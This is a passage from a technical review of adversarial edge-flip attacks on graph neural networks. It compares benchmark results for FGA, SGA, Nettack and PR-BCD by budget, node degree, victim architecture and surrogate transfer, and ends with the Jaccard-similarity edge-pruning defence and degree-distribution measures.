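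This makes L1D-RND a more demanding baseline than random flips, and unlike DICE, it doesn't need the nodes' classes. An attack that trains a surrogate and computes gradients should do clearly better than L1D-RND to justify the effort.

### Results with one flip

Each cell gives the misclassification rates, in percent, for a GCN victim after a single flip, first for evasion and then for poisoning.

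| | L1D-RND | FGA | SGA | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.2, 15.5 | 27.9, 30.0 | 26.3, 29.3 | 29.6, 33.5 |
| Citeseer | 15.2, 16.3 | 25.5, 31.9 | 23.5, 25.2 | 28.1, 36.4 |
| Pubmed | 10.9, 9.7 | 35.6, 35.3 | 34.3, 34.1 | 33.7, 34.1 |
| Squirrel | 24.9, 34.7 | 62.4, 63.9 | 52.0, 53.5 | 1.9, 2.8 |
| Chameleon | 21.9, 35.6 | 62.4, 66.4 | 45.5, 51.5 | 3.1, 7.9 |

On the citation graphs, the standard deviations across runs are mostly between 3 and 7 points. (The benchmark's main table prints them as fractions next to percentages, so 4 points appears as 0.04, but the appendix has the correct values.) With 15 runs, the uncertainty in each average is about one or two points, perhaps more because runs on the same split are not independent.

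The baseline is clearly weaker than the other attacks on these three graphs, but FGA, SGA and Nettack perform about the same on Pubmed and differ by only a few points on Cora. The largest gap is on Citeseer, where Nettack beat SGA by 11 points in the poisoning test. Li and colleagues had found SGA and Nettack about equally effective when the budget was the target's degree. With only one flip, the attacker can't make up for a poor first choice, so errors in SGA's edge scores probably matter more. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and colleagues gave both attacks the same surrogate weights and the benchmark did not.

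The results also don't support Chen and colleagues' finding that direct FGA needs about half as many flips as Nettack on Cora and Citeseer. If that were generally true, FGA should have a large lead at small budgets, but Nettack did slightly better with one flip on both graphs.

Retraining usually helped the attacker. Averaged over the three citation graphs and four victim architectures, Nettack's one-flip rate rose from 27.76% under evasion to 32.48% under poisoning. This is an increase of 4.72 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms, though Ngo and colleagues call it a "4.72% relative increase". The rise came from Cora and Citeseer, while on Pubmed the rate fell slightly, from 31.03% to 30.09%.

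Some of the increase may come from retraining itself rather than the flip. Ten of the 50 targets are nodes that the victim barely classified correctly, so a retrained model might misclassify some of them even on the clean graph. Retraining without any flips would measure this effect, but the published tables do not include this control. The effect probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because on Citeseer retraining raised Nettack's success rate by 8 points and the baseline's by only 1.

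### More flips on the citation graphs

The next table shows how the poisoning rates for a GCN change with the budget:

| | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, L1D-RND | 15.5 | 23.3 | 30.3 | 33.5 | 34.7 |
| Cora, FGA | 30.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| Cora, SGA | 29.3 | 48.1 | 55.9 | 60.0 | 63.7 |
| Cora, Nettack | 33.5 | 51.9 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
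| Citeseer, L1D-RND | 16.3 | 29.9 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 42.9 |
| Citeseer, FGA | 31.9 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| Citeseer, SGA | 25.2 | 44.1 | 53.2 | 54.5 | 60.3 |
| Citeseer, Nettack | 36.4 | 51.7 | 55.9 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Pubmed, L1D-RND | 9.7 | 15.5 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 23.2 |
| Pubmed, FGA | 35.3 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| Pubmed, SGA | 34.1 | 41.6 | 50.9 | 54.0 | 54.4 |
| Pubmed, Nettack | 34.1 | 54.8 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 58.4 |

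The second flip raises the success rate substantially in most rows, while the fourth and fifth raise it much less. After five flips, the gradient attacks and Nettack all have success rates between 54% and 65%, far below the near-total success in the original papers. The mix of targets explains part of this gap. If none of the 10 highest-degree nodes changes label, the rate can't exceed 80%, and some of the 10 nodes that the victim classifies most confidently probably keep their labels after five flips too.

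The attacks differ most with two flips on Pubmed, where Nettack reached 54.8% and SGA 41.6%. By five flips, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Testing only at one large budget can therefore make two attacks look equal even when one is much more effective with fewer flips.

On the citation graphs, Nettack was the best attack in 36 of 48 evasion comparisons with two to five edge flips across all four victim architectures. Against a GCN, however, PR-BCD beat Nettack at every budget on Cora and Citeseer. On homophilous graphs, Nettack came first with an average rank of 1.64 out of seven across the settings. FGA came second at 3.10, and the baseline came last at 6.27.

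### Why the ranking changes on heterophilous graphs

On Squirrel and Chameleon, FGA came first with an average rank of 1.92, and the baseline moved up to 2.33. Nettack fell to 5.48, the second-worst average rank. However, PR-BCD beat FGA on Squirrel with one flip under evasion, reaching 69.9% against FGA's 62.4%.

Nettack's poor result is surprising because the attack evaluates the full effect of each flip on its surrogate. On Squirrel it changed only 1.9% of the labels, while a baseline that uses no information about the victim changed 24.9%. Nettack's linear surrogate can't be the whole reason, because SGA also uses a linear surrogate and changed 52.0%. Nettack also rejects flips that disturb the degree distribution, and on these graphs that test may exclude the most damaging edges. GOttack, which shares much of Nettack's scoring procedure, also did badly on Squirrel, changing 13.3%. Running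 Nettack without the degree test would show how much the test contributes. Until that is done, the result is better evidence about this implementation than about the value of evaluating each flip's full effect.

FGA's high success also needs explaining, because the average node has roughly 30 links in Chameleon and 80 in Squirrel, and one new edge should have little effect in a model that averages evenly over neighbours. Many targets may have had small margins before the attack, because a node's neighbours are less informative about its class in a heterophilous graph. The tuning also allowed victim models that sum the neighbours' features or take their maximum, where a single neighbour can have a large influence.

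Ngo and colleagues tuned a separate victim model for each split, which might also explain why the baseline's results vary so much. On Squirrel, its one-flip evasion rate averages 24.9% with a standard deviation of 33.1 points, which suggests that it worked very well in some runs and hardly at all in others.

Further flips add less on the heterophilous graphs than on the homophilous ones. Averaged over all attacks and undefended victims, the misclassification rate rose from 33.96% with one flip to 46.86% with five on the heterophilous graphs, and from 27.78% to 52.21% on the homophilous graphs. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the first flip does more damage on heterophilous graphs. However, the two averages cover different victims, because the experiments included four architectures for each citation graph but only three for Chameleon and two for Squirrel.

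### Attacks on a graph with 169,343 nodes

Only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished on OGB-arXiv within the 120-hour limit. FGA ran out of memory because the implementation stores a dense matrix, which takes more than 100 GB for this graph, and the graphics cards had only 44 GB. Nettack took about 21 minutes to find one flip for one target, or more than 17 hours to find one flip for each of 50 targets. SGA took about half a second per target after training its surrogate.

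These are the evasion rates for a GCN victim, in percent:

| | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 16.0 | 30.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 36.7 |
| PR-BCD | 23.3 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 39.3 |
| SGA | 36.7 | 48.7 | 56.0 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

SGA leads by a wide margin at every budget, and the poisoning results are nearly the same. They come from three runs on a single split, so each cell covers 150 attacks, and they do not show how much the choice of training nodes matters. PR-BCD, designed for large graphs, was barely better than the baseline from the third flip on.

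The results don't show that SGA would beat FGA on a graph of this size. FGA slightly outperformed SGA on most of the smaller graphs, and a version of direct FGA that stored only the target's row of the gradient matrix would need far less memory.

Nor is SGA always faster. For 50 targets on Cora with one flip each, FGA took 0.36 seconds in total, SGA 16.9 and Nettack 19.7. On Pubmed, FGA took 13.7 seconds with one flip and 59.3 with five, while SGA's time stayed between 18 and 20 seconds. SGA thus overtook FGA at two flips, and its advantage grew with the budget. (In describing the baseline's speed, Ngo and colleagues quote SGA's times on Cora by mistake. L1D-RND took less than a second.)

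### Misclassification by node degree

The benchmark's clearest finding is that nodes with many links are hard to attack. Averaged over the undefended victims and the three citation graphs, the attacks changed the labels of only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets under poisoning. Ngo and colleagues also break the evasion results down by exact degree for Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD, averaged over four victim architectures. A selection of these rates, in percent, shows the trend:

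| Target's links | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 8 | 50 | 26 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 12 | 47 | 19 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

The decline is not perfectly smooth. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the local structure around a node and biases in the model also play a part, but the small number of well-connected nodes is a simpler explanation. For nodes with 12 links in Cora, the standard deviation is 41 points. The table omits the number of flips the attacks used, so the trend is more informative than the individual values.

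Success rates depend even more on node degree for attack variants that change word features instead of edges, averaging 94.9% on low-degree nodes and 11.9% on high-degree ones.

Chen and colleagues tested FGA on hub nodes in 2018 and found them harder to attack. Ngo and colleagues therefore overstate the novelty when they write that this weakness went undetected because earlier work used small graphs with few links per node. The benchmark's contribution is to measure the effect for many attacks and victims under the same conditions.

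Selecting targets by degree lowered the misclassification rate by 9.8 points on average. The drop was 6.9 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15.0 on Pubmed. For PR-BCD against a GCN on Pubmed with three flips, it was about 26 points. The attacks did not change, so these differences come entirely from the choice of targets.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations which ignore degree overstate how fragile these models are. But their own mix of targets doesn't represent typical nodes either, because the 10 best-connected test nodes make up a fifth of the benchmark's targets and only about half a percent of Cora's test set. A random sample, such as Li and colleagues' 1,000 nodes, better represents the risk to an average paper, while the high-degree targets are more relevant to the risk to a prominent account on a social network. Reporting each group separately would measure both risks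 well, which a single average over all 50 targets does not.

### The effect of tuning the victim

Ngo and colleagues also repeated the experiments without tuning. Tuning changed the misclassification rate by between −16.4 and +19.1 points, with an average absolute change of 5.2 points. That average is larger than most of the gaps between FGA and SGA on the citation graphs, so two papers that tune their victim models differently could easily disagree about which attack is better.

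Whether tuning makes a victim easier or harder to attack depends on the graph and the architecture. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned victims were generally easier to attack. The largest example that Ngo and colleagues describe is SGA against GIN (the graph isomorphism network, which sums over neighbours in its standard form), where tuning changed the poisoning rate by 15.3 points on average across budgets. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made the victim more robust. It also weakened the baseline by 9.2 points on average against GIN and GraphSAGE, another common architecture, and the baseline fell almost three places in the ranking as a result.

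Tuning selects for accuracy on the clean graph, so there is no obvious reason for it to push robustness in one direction. The comparison also changes both the victim and the surrogate, because the untuned experiments used untuned surrogates too. A more vulnerable victim or a better surrogate would each raise the misclassification rate, and separating the two effects would require testing tuned victims with untuned surrogates. Ngo and colleagues did not vary how the models' starting weights are drawn, although they cite work showing that this can also affect robustness.

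## Transfer from surrogate to victim models

A company that classifies accounts or papers has no reason to publish its model, so an outside attacker usually has no victim gradients to follow. A surrogate supplies gradients without a single query to the victim, and training one is cheap. In the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, preparing FGA's GCN surrogate took 0.7 seconds on Cora and 1.9 on Pubmed. SGA's SGC took 1.6 and 10.5 seconds, and only 3.9 on OGB-arXiv. (The SGC is the simpler model, so its slower training on the small graphs probably comes from the tuned settings.)

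A surrogate is useful only if the edge flips that change its prediction for the target node also change the victim's. Matching accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because two models can predict nearly the same labels on the clean graph even though adding one edge shifts their predictions for the target by different amounts.

### Why the same edges can mislead different models

The main argument for transfer is that the victim model has to use the target's neighbours in some way. In a homophilous citation graph, a paper's neighbours are good evidence of its class, and a model that ignored them would lose the advantage of using a graph. Linking the target to several papers from another class corrupts that evidence for any model that relies on it.

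The similar decision boundaries that Chen and colleagues pointed to are weaker support. Models trained on the same clean graph could agree about ordinary papers but disagree about a paper with an unusual set of neighbours, which is what an attack produces.

Attacks should transfer less well when the victim combines neighbours' features differently from the surrogate. GraphSAGE concatenates a node's own features with a summary of its neighbours' features, so each part gets its own learned weights. A graph attention network (GAT) can weight neighbours unequally, GIN usually sums their features, and other models take the maximum.

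The averaging example from the discussion of FGA shows how much these choices can matter. The target has a score of −1 and its neighbours have −1 and −0.5. FGA adds a +2 node and then a +1 node. Here are the resulting scores under different rules, where a positive score means misclassification:

| Rule | Clean | +2 node added | +1 node added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.833 | −0.125 | +0.100 |
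| Half own score, half neighbours' average | −0.875 | −0.417 | −0.313 |
| Attention, new neighbours at half weight | −0.833 | −0.429 | −0.250 |
| Attention, new neighbours at double weight | −0.833 | +0.300 | +0.500 |
| Sum | −2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Maximum | −0.5 | +2 | +2 |

The two flips succeed against the plain average but fail when the target's own score keeps half the weight. Under that rule, the neighbours' average would have to exceed +1, which would take four +2 nodes. No number of +1 nodes would be enough. Attention can make the attack easier or harder, depending on how much weight the model gives the new neighbours. The sum always has the same sign as the average, so in this simple model it changes label after the same flips. The maximum is the easiest rule to attack because a single extreme neighbour determines the result.

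Two other designs can drop the added edge. GraphSAGE can sample a fixed number of neighbours and ignore the rest, though this makes no difference to a target with fewer neighbours than the sample size. Cluster-GCN divides the graph into densely connected clusters and averages only within them during training. An edge that joins the target to a distant class is likely to run between clusters and so be left out.

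### FGA's edges against network embeddings

Chen and colleagues tested whether FGA's attacks transfer to five network-embedding methods. Each method gives every node a vector of 128 numbers, from which a separate logistic regression predicts the node's class. DeepWalk generates random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that occur close together on them. Node2vec makes the walks more flexible, and LINE resembles DeepWalk restricted to immediate neighbours. GraRep derives its vectors from the probabilities of reaching one node from another in a given number of steps. GraphGAN learns its vectors by training two networks against each other.

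None of these methods averages neighbours' features as a GCN does, but wrong-class edges can still cause misclassification. If a target with two links gains a link to a node in another class, a third of the walks that start at the target go to that node on their first step, and the target's vector moves towards that class.

The limit was again 20 flips per target. For random targets on Cora, each cell gives the success rate and the average number of modified links:

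| Victim | Direct FGA | Nettack | DICE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraRep | 100%, 5.6 | 97.2%, 5.9 | 89.1%, 7.4 | 9.4%, 18.4 |
| DeepWalk | 97.2%, 6.3 | 94.1%, 7.2 | 93.5%, 7.2 | 12.2%, 17.7 |
| node2vec | 100%, 5.6 | 97.3%, 6.8 | 89.1%, 7.4 | 9.4%, 18.4 |
| LINE | 96.0%, 6.4 | 96.3%, 7.0 | 89.0%, 7.7 | 13.1%, 18.1 |
| GraphGAN | 96.0%, 6.4 | 92.3%, 8.8 | 84.6%, 8.0 | 8.5%, 18.6 |

(The DICE and random figures for GraRep and node2vec are identical, which may be a copying error.)

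Chen and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of strong transferability, but DICE does almost as well without any surrogate. On average, direct FGA needed about six fewer flips than DICE against a GCN, but only 1.5 fewer against the embeddings. So most of FGA's success here comes from connecting the target to nodes of other classes, and only a little from using the gradient to choose which ones.

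On Citeseer, random flips anywhere in the graph succeeded on 32% to 37% of targets against four of the embedding methods, compared with 2.5% against the GCN. If the reported averages are right, the successful random attacks on DeepWalk took only about five flips in a graph with 4,732 links, so they would rarely have touched anything near the target. It seems more likely that the embeddings already misclassified many of these targets, or that the targets' predicted labels changed whenever the embedding was recomputed. The published tables don't include the embeddings' accuracy on the clean graph, so readers can't subtract this effect from the reported success rates.

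Hub nodes provide a better test because wrong-class links at random do less damage to them. The table gives success rates in percent on the 40 hubs of each graph:

| | GraRep | DeepWalk | node2vec | LINE | GraphGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs, direct FGA | 57.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 12.2 | 17.5 |
| Polblogs, DICE | 17.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| Cora, direct FGA | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 82.6 |
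| Cora, DICE | 54.9 | 60.5 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 54.8 |
| Citeseer, direct FGA | 87.9 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| Citeseer, DICE | 61.1 | 61.1 | 55.6 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

FGA leads DICE by at least 20 points in every comparison on Cora and Citeseer, so the GCN's gradients carry some information that applies to embeddings. On Polblogs, the gradients help against GraRep, DeepWalk and node2vec but not against LINE. Transfer also takes more flips. On the Citeseer hubs, direct FGA needed an average of 5.2 flips against a GCN and about 12 against each embedding.

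Indirect flips on those hubs barely transferred. They succeeded on 66% of the targets against the GCN, but on only 6% to 14% against the embeddings. An indirect flip may well work by bringing misleading word features to the target's neighbours, and those features would not affect an embedding method that uses only the links.

Chen and colleagues also tried to hide nodes from community detection, which groups nodes without using labels. They chose flips on a GCN, recomputed the embeddings and grouped them with K-means. On a network of 105 political books, direct FGA succeeded on 85% to 92% of targets, Nettack on 81% to 89% and DICE on 44% to 77%. On a social network of dolphins, FGA succeeded on at least 95%. Nettack succeeded on only 5% to 21%, far less than DICE, perhaps because Nettack's degree test excludes most useful flips in such a small network. These conditions are generous for any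 attack, because 20 flips amount to almost 5% of the 441 links between the books.

### SGA's edges against other graph neural networks

The poisoning tests of Li and colleagues are more informative, because on citation graphs their budget is usually far below 20 flips. After flips chosen on an SGC, other architectures still classified these percentages of targets correctly:

| | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | Cluster-GCN |
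|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cora** | | | | |
| No attack | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| DICE, direct | 60.2 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| SGA, direct | 2.1 | 15.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |
| SGA, influence | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 57.1 |
| **Citeseer** | | | | |
| No attack | 71.6 | 72.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| DICE, direct | 57.8 | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| SGA, direct | 3.8 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 19.9 |
| SGA, influence | 38.5 | 45.2 | 40.2 | 48.1 |
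| **Pubmed** | | | | |
| No attack | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.1 | 85.7 |
| DICE, direct | 67.1 | 57.8 | 72.3 | 64.0 |
| SGA, direct | 2.0 | 9.3 | 30.6 | 15.7 |
| SGA, influence | 70.7 | 70.0 | 82.6 | 67.8 |

In the direct attack, the flips worked almost as well on a GCN as on the SGC. They were clearly less effective on the other architectures, but still lowered the accuracy of GraphSAGE, the most resistant, to between 26% and 31%. DICE with the same budget left GraphSAGE at 57% or more, so choosing edges on a surrogate made the attack much more effective.

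The near-perfect transfer to the GCN is partly due to the large budget of edge flips. Under the weaker influence attack, the SGC still classified 46.2% of the Cora targets correctly, and the GCN 56.2%. The GCN's accuracy was also higher by 5 points on Citeseer, 7 on Pubmed and 5 on Reddit. The ReLU therefore does make the transferred attack less effective, but the direct attack has enough flips to compensate.

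Li and colleagues suggest several reasons why the attacks work less well on the other models. The attacker doesn't know their architecture, GAT can give less weight to some neighbours, and Cluster-GCN averages only within its clusters. They think GraphSAGE is more robust because it joins the node's own features to those of its neighbours, and a structural attack doesn't change the node's own features. This fits the example above, in which the target's own score kept half the weight.

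DICE, which chooses wrong-class neighbours at random, tests whether these models resist wrong-class edges in general. On Cora, it lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points on all four architectures. GraphSAGE resisted these random neighbours no better than a GCN, but it resisted the ones chosen by SGA much better. This suggests that SGA's flips are partly tailored to the way an SGC averages. Another explanation may be that DICE only changes the predicted labels of easy targets, while GraphSAGE's separate treatment of a node's own features protects the harder ones. On Pubmed, GraphSAGE withstood DICE best and GAT worst, so attention doesn't reliably protect against bad neighbours.

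The influence attack barely affected GraphSAGE on Pubmed, where accuracy fell from 86.1% to 82.6%. Some of these small differences are noise. On Cora, GAT's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 86.0% when the attacker randomly flipped the neighbours' edges, so gaps of about two points are weak evidence of an effect.

### Four victims in the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues kept each attack's surrogate fixed while varying the victim, because a real attacker may not know the victim's architecture. The victim models without defenses were GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA, the last of which combines several kinds of aggregation.

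These are the misclassification rates on Cora, in percent, after two flips and without retraining the victim:

| | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 22.5 | 37.1 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| FGA | 46.1 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 40.4 |
| SGA | 44.7 | 34.7 | 33.5 | 40.3 |
| PR-BCD | 53.9 | 40.5 | 35.5 | 43.1 |
| Nettack | 49.6 | 45.2 | 41.9 | 49.9 |

On a GCN, FGA beat the baseline, which links the target to a well-connected random node, by 24 points. On the other three architectures, neither FGA nor SGA beat it. The baseline's rates vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points on GIN, so its small leads over these attacks mean little, but the loss of FGA's 24-point lead is hard to attribute to chance. Only Nettack stayed about 8 points ahead of the baseline on all three architectures.

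With a single edge flip, the baseline was the most effective of the seven attacks against PNA on Cora and Citeseer. It caused PNA to misclassify 33.2% of targets on Cora, compared with 26.1% for FGA and 31.7% for SGA. One of PNA's aggregation rules may be especially sensitive to well-connected neighbours, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

The gradient attacks recover with more flips and a retrained victim. The next table gives the poisoning rates:

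| | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 4 flips, FGA | 60.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.7 |
| Cora, 4 flips, SGA | 60.0 | 62.4 | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| Citeseer, 4 flips, FGA | 60.1 | 63.9 | 59.2 | 66.3 |
| Citeseer, 4 flips, SGA | 54.5 | 62.0 | 49.5 | 63.3 |
| Pubmed, 3 flips, FGA | 55.3 | 45.5 | 35.7 | 41.7 |
| Pubmed, 3 flips, SGA | 50.9 | 44.0 | 32.1 | 36.9 |

On Cora with four flips, FGA beats the baseline by 22 points on GIN and 16 on GraphSAGE. Retraining explains much of the change. With two flips on GIN, retraining raised FGA's rate from 31.1% to 46.3% but the baseline's only from 37.1% to 38.0%. Why retraining helps FGA more is unclear. If it only made the victim's labels less stable, the baseline's rate should also have risen by more than 0.9 points. A claim that FGA's edges transfer to GIN depends heavily on whether the experiment tests evasion or poisoning.

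On Cora and Citeseer, GIN and PNA were more vulnerable than the GCN to edge flips chosen on a GCN. A victim's fragility can therefore outweigh the effect of a mismatch between surrogate and victim. On Pubmed, the GCN was the most vulnerable, though GIN's rates there had standard deviations above 20 points.

GraphSAGE was again the most resistant on the citation graphs. Averaged over three graphs and five budgets, GraphSAGE misclassified 48.0% of Nettack's targets under poisoning, while the other architectures misclassified between 53.4% and 57.4%. GraphSAGE's advantage here is much smaller than the one Li and colleagues found under SGA. Tuning may be one reason, since a tuned GraphSAGE that takes the maximum over neighbours may be easier to mislead than one that averages. A tuned GCN victim may also aggregate differently from the GCN surrogate.

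On OGB-arXiv, the order reversed. After five flips under evasion, SGA misclassified 58.7% of targets on a GCN and 71.3% on GraphSAGE. PR-BCD's rate fell from 39.3% on the GCN to 28.0% on GraphSAGE, below the baseline's 34.7%. These numbers are rough, but SGA's lead of 43 points over PR-BCD on GraphSAGE is far larger than the variation between runs. There is evidently no fixed ranking of architectures by how well they resist transferred flips.

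### Is the surrogate or the scoring rule responsible?

SGA and PR-BCD differ in both their surrogates and their methods of choosing edges, so the OGB-arXiv result can't separate the two. Li and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because Nettack, GradArgmax and SGA all used the same SGC with the same weights. The table shows how many more percentage points of targets survived the other two direct attacks than survived SGA:

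| | SGC | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | Cluster-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Nettack | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Citeseer, Nettack | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −2.3 | 11.0 |
| Pubmed, Nettack | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Cora, GradArgmax | 23.7 | 30.5 | 18.6 | 5.1 | 28.0 |
| Citeseer, GradArgmax | 10.4 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 14.9 |
| Pubmed, GradArgmax | 13.2 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 32.6 |

With the same surrogate, Nettack and SGA transferred about equally well, except to Cluster-GCN on Citeseer. Nettack evaluates each flip in full, while SGA relies on a gradient, so more accurate scores on the surrogate evidently didn't help much when the victim was a GAT or GraphSAGE.

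GradArgmax was weaker than SGA, but it was already weaker on the SGC surrogate, so transfer can't be the main cause. It differs from SGA in its loss, its candidate edges and computing its gradients only once. With GraphSAGE as the victim, its disadvantage nearly disappeared on Cora and Citeseer. An attacker can therefore gain a lot on the surrogate by choosing better edges but keep only a fraction of that gain on a different victim.

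In the benchmark, by contrast, attacks with the same type of surrogate transferred differently. Ngo and colleagues write that PR-BCD has limited effect on victims that differ significantly from its GCN surrogate. Under evasion, PR-BCD's average rank among the seven attacks was 2.47 on a GCN, ahead of FGA's 3.40. FGA ranked ahead of PR-BCD on GIN (3.60 to 3.73), GraphSAGE (3.00 to 3.93) and PNA (3.87 to 4.60).

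But FGA also uses a GCN surrogate, so the mismatch can't by itself explain why PR-BCD lost more. PR-BCD may fit the surrogate's peculiarities more closely because it optimises many fractional edges together, whereas FGA chooses edges one at a time. The finding is also only an average. On Cora, PR-BCD still beat FGA on every architecture with one to three flips; the table shows the two-flip results.

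Attacks that use a linear surrogate might transfer better because the surrogate has fewer peculiarities to fit, but the evidence is mixed. Nettack, whose original surrogate is linear, improved its average rank from 2.20 on the GCN to between 1.27 and 1.53 on the other victims, and SGA improved from 5.13 to between 4.27 and 4.60. GOttack, which scores edges in a similar way, worsened from 2.87 to between 3.27 and 4.07. An attack's rank can also improve merely because competing attacks get worse.

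A cleaner experiment would run one scoring rule, such as FGA's, on GCN, SGC and GraphSAGE surrogates and test each set of flips on every victim. Li and colleagues' comparison of different values of $k$ only partly does this, because it changed more than the surrogate. The experiment would also need several training runs per surrogate, since the variation in gradients that Liu and colleagues found could stop some flips from transferring even between two GCNs with identical settings.

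Ngo and colleagues removed the surrogate in one comparison, running PR-BCD directly on defended victims with each victim's own gradients. They report only marginal differences from the version with a GCN surrogate. If mismatch between surrogate and victim were PR-BCD's main weakness, direct access should have helped much more. However, the comparison covers only defended models, and PR-BCD may have trouble optimising through a defence even with the right gradients. The same test on an undefended GraphSAGE or GIN would be more informative.

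## What the changed edges look like and how defences remove them

The most damaging edges in a citation graph usually connect the target to papers it has little in common with. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in graphs changed by FGSM, JSMA, Nettack and IG-JSMA. The attacks tended to add edges rather than delete them, though the paper gives no counts. Most of the added edges joined the target to nodes with different labels and few shared features. A defender can look for such edges without knowing which attack to expect.

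### Measuring how much two papers share

Wu and colleagues compare papers by their Jaccard similarity, the number of words that occur in both papers divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

$M_{11}$ counts the words found in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those found in only one. Suppose one paper contains "graph", "kernel", "learning" and "network", and another contains "learning", "network" and "protein". They share two of five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.4. A third paper containing only "enzyme" and "protein" shares no words with the first, so their similarity is 0.

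Node 200 in Cora-ML, which has three links, is one example. Nettack deleted the node's link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with it. Nettack could also have changed word features but did not. For nodes that a GCN classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8, histograms show many more low-similarity neighbours after FGSM than before.

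This is to be expected from SGA's formula, because a paper whose words point strongly to the wrong class probably has few words in common with a typical paper in the true class.

Wu and colleagues first tried a defence in which the GCN learns a weight for each edge during training. They tested it on one confidently classified Cora-ML node that they had attacked with Nettack. A GCN retrained after the attack without the defence misclassified the node with a confidence of 0.998, while one with learned edge weights classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912. The attack had added every edge that joined nodes with zero similarity, and most of these edges received low weights. The example covers only one node, but it suggested a simpler defence that needs no extra parameters.

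### Deleting edges between papers with no shared words

The simpler defence computes the similarity of every linked pair before training and deletes each edge with a similarity of 0. It checks each edge once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of edges.

On clean graphs, the defence barely changed a GCN's accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. However, Wu and colleagues excluded training runs with an accuracy of 75% or less on Cora-ML and 65% or less on Citeseer, so these averages would not show whether the defence made bad runs more common.

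The table shows the share of the 40 targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly after each attack, and the average classification margin with the defence. (The paper's caption calls the shares error rates, but the text treats them as accuracy.)

| | Cora-ML: no defence | With defence | Margin with defence | Citeseer: no defence | With defence | Margin with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
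| FGSM | 2.5% | 62.5% | 0.299 | 2.5% | 82.5% | 0.451 |
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60.0% | 0.242 | 2.5% | 77.5% | 0.421 |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75.0% | 0.397 | 2.5% | 80.0% | 0.495 |

The improvement is large, but Wu and colleagues understate the remaining errors when they write that "a few nodes" were still misclassified. On Cora-ML, 16 of the 40 targets stayed misclassified after Nettack and 15 after FGSM. The average margins also stayed well below their clean values of 0.693 and 0.636. IG-JSMA produced the lowest margins without a defence, but it did less damage than Nettack when a defence was used. The difference on Cora-ML was six targets, which is weak evidence for a ranking.

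Some attacks survive because the defence can't restore a deleted edge, such as the one node 200 lost. The defence also keeps any added edge between papers that share even one word.

Ngo and colleagues tested this defence again in their 2026 benchmark, under the name GCN-Jaccard, and found a much smaller benefit. Averaged over seven attacks, three citation graphs and both evasion and poisoning, GCN-Jaccard misclassified 24.8% of targets after one edge flip and 50.9% after five, compared with 27.8% and 52.2% for undefended victim models.

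The weak result on Pubmed may be due to its vocabulary of only 500 words, compared with 1,433 for Cora and 3,703 for Citeseer. A smaller vocabulary makes two unrelated papers more likely to share a word. The results on Cora are harder to explain. The benchmark's paper also describes the rule backwards, as deleting edges whose similarity exceeds a threshold. This is probably just an error in the text, but it is worth checking the code before relying on these figures.

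### Traces in the degree distribution

A defender could also look for changes in the number of links per node. In many graphs, the share of nodes with $x$ links is roughly proportional to $x^{-q}$, a power law. According to Li and colleagues, Nettack estimates $q$ before and after a flip and allows the flip only if a test statistic comparing the two fits stays below about 0.004.

Li and colleagues' own measure, which they apply after an attack, uses degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others with a similar number of links. Let $M_{ij}$ be the share of edges that join a node of degree $i$ to one of degree $j$, let $\alpha_i$ be the sum of row $i$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the distribution $\alpha$. For an undirected graph, the coefficient is

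$$r = \frac{\sum_{ij} ij \left( M_{ij} - \alpha_i \alpha_j \right)}{\sigma^2}$$

It is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge. In a star, every edge joins the hub to a node with one link, so $r = -1$. The degree assortativity change, or DAC, averages the shift in $r$ over separate attacks on a set of targets and divides it by the clean value:

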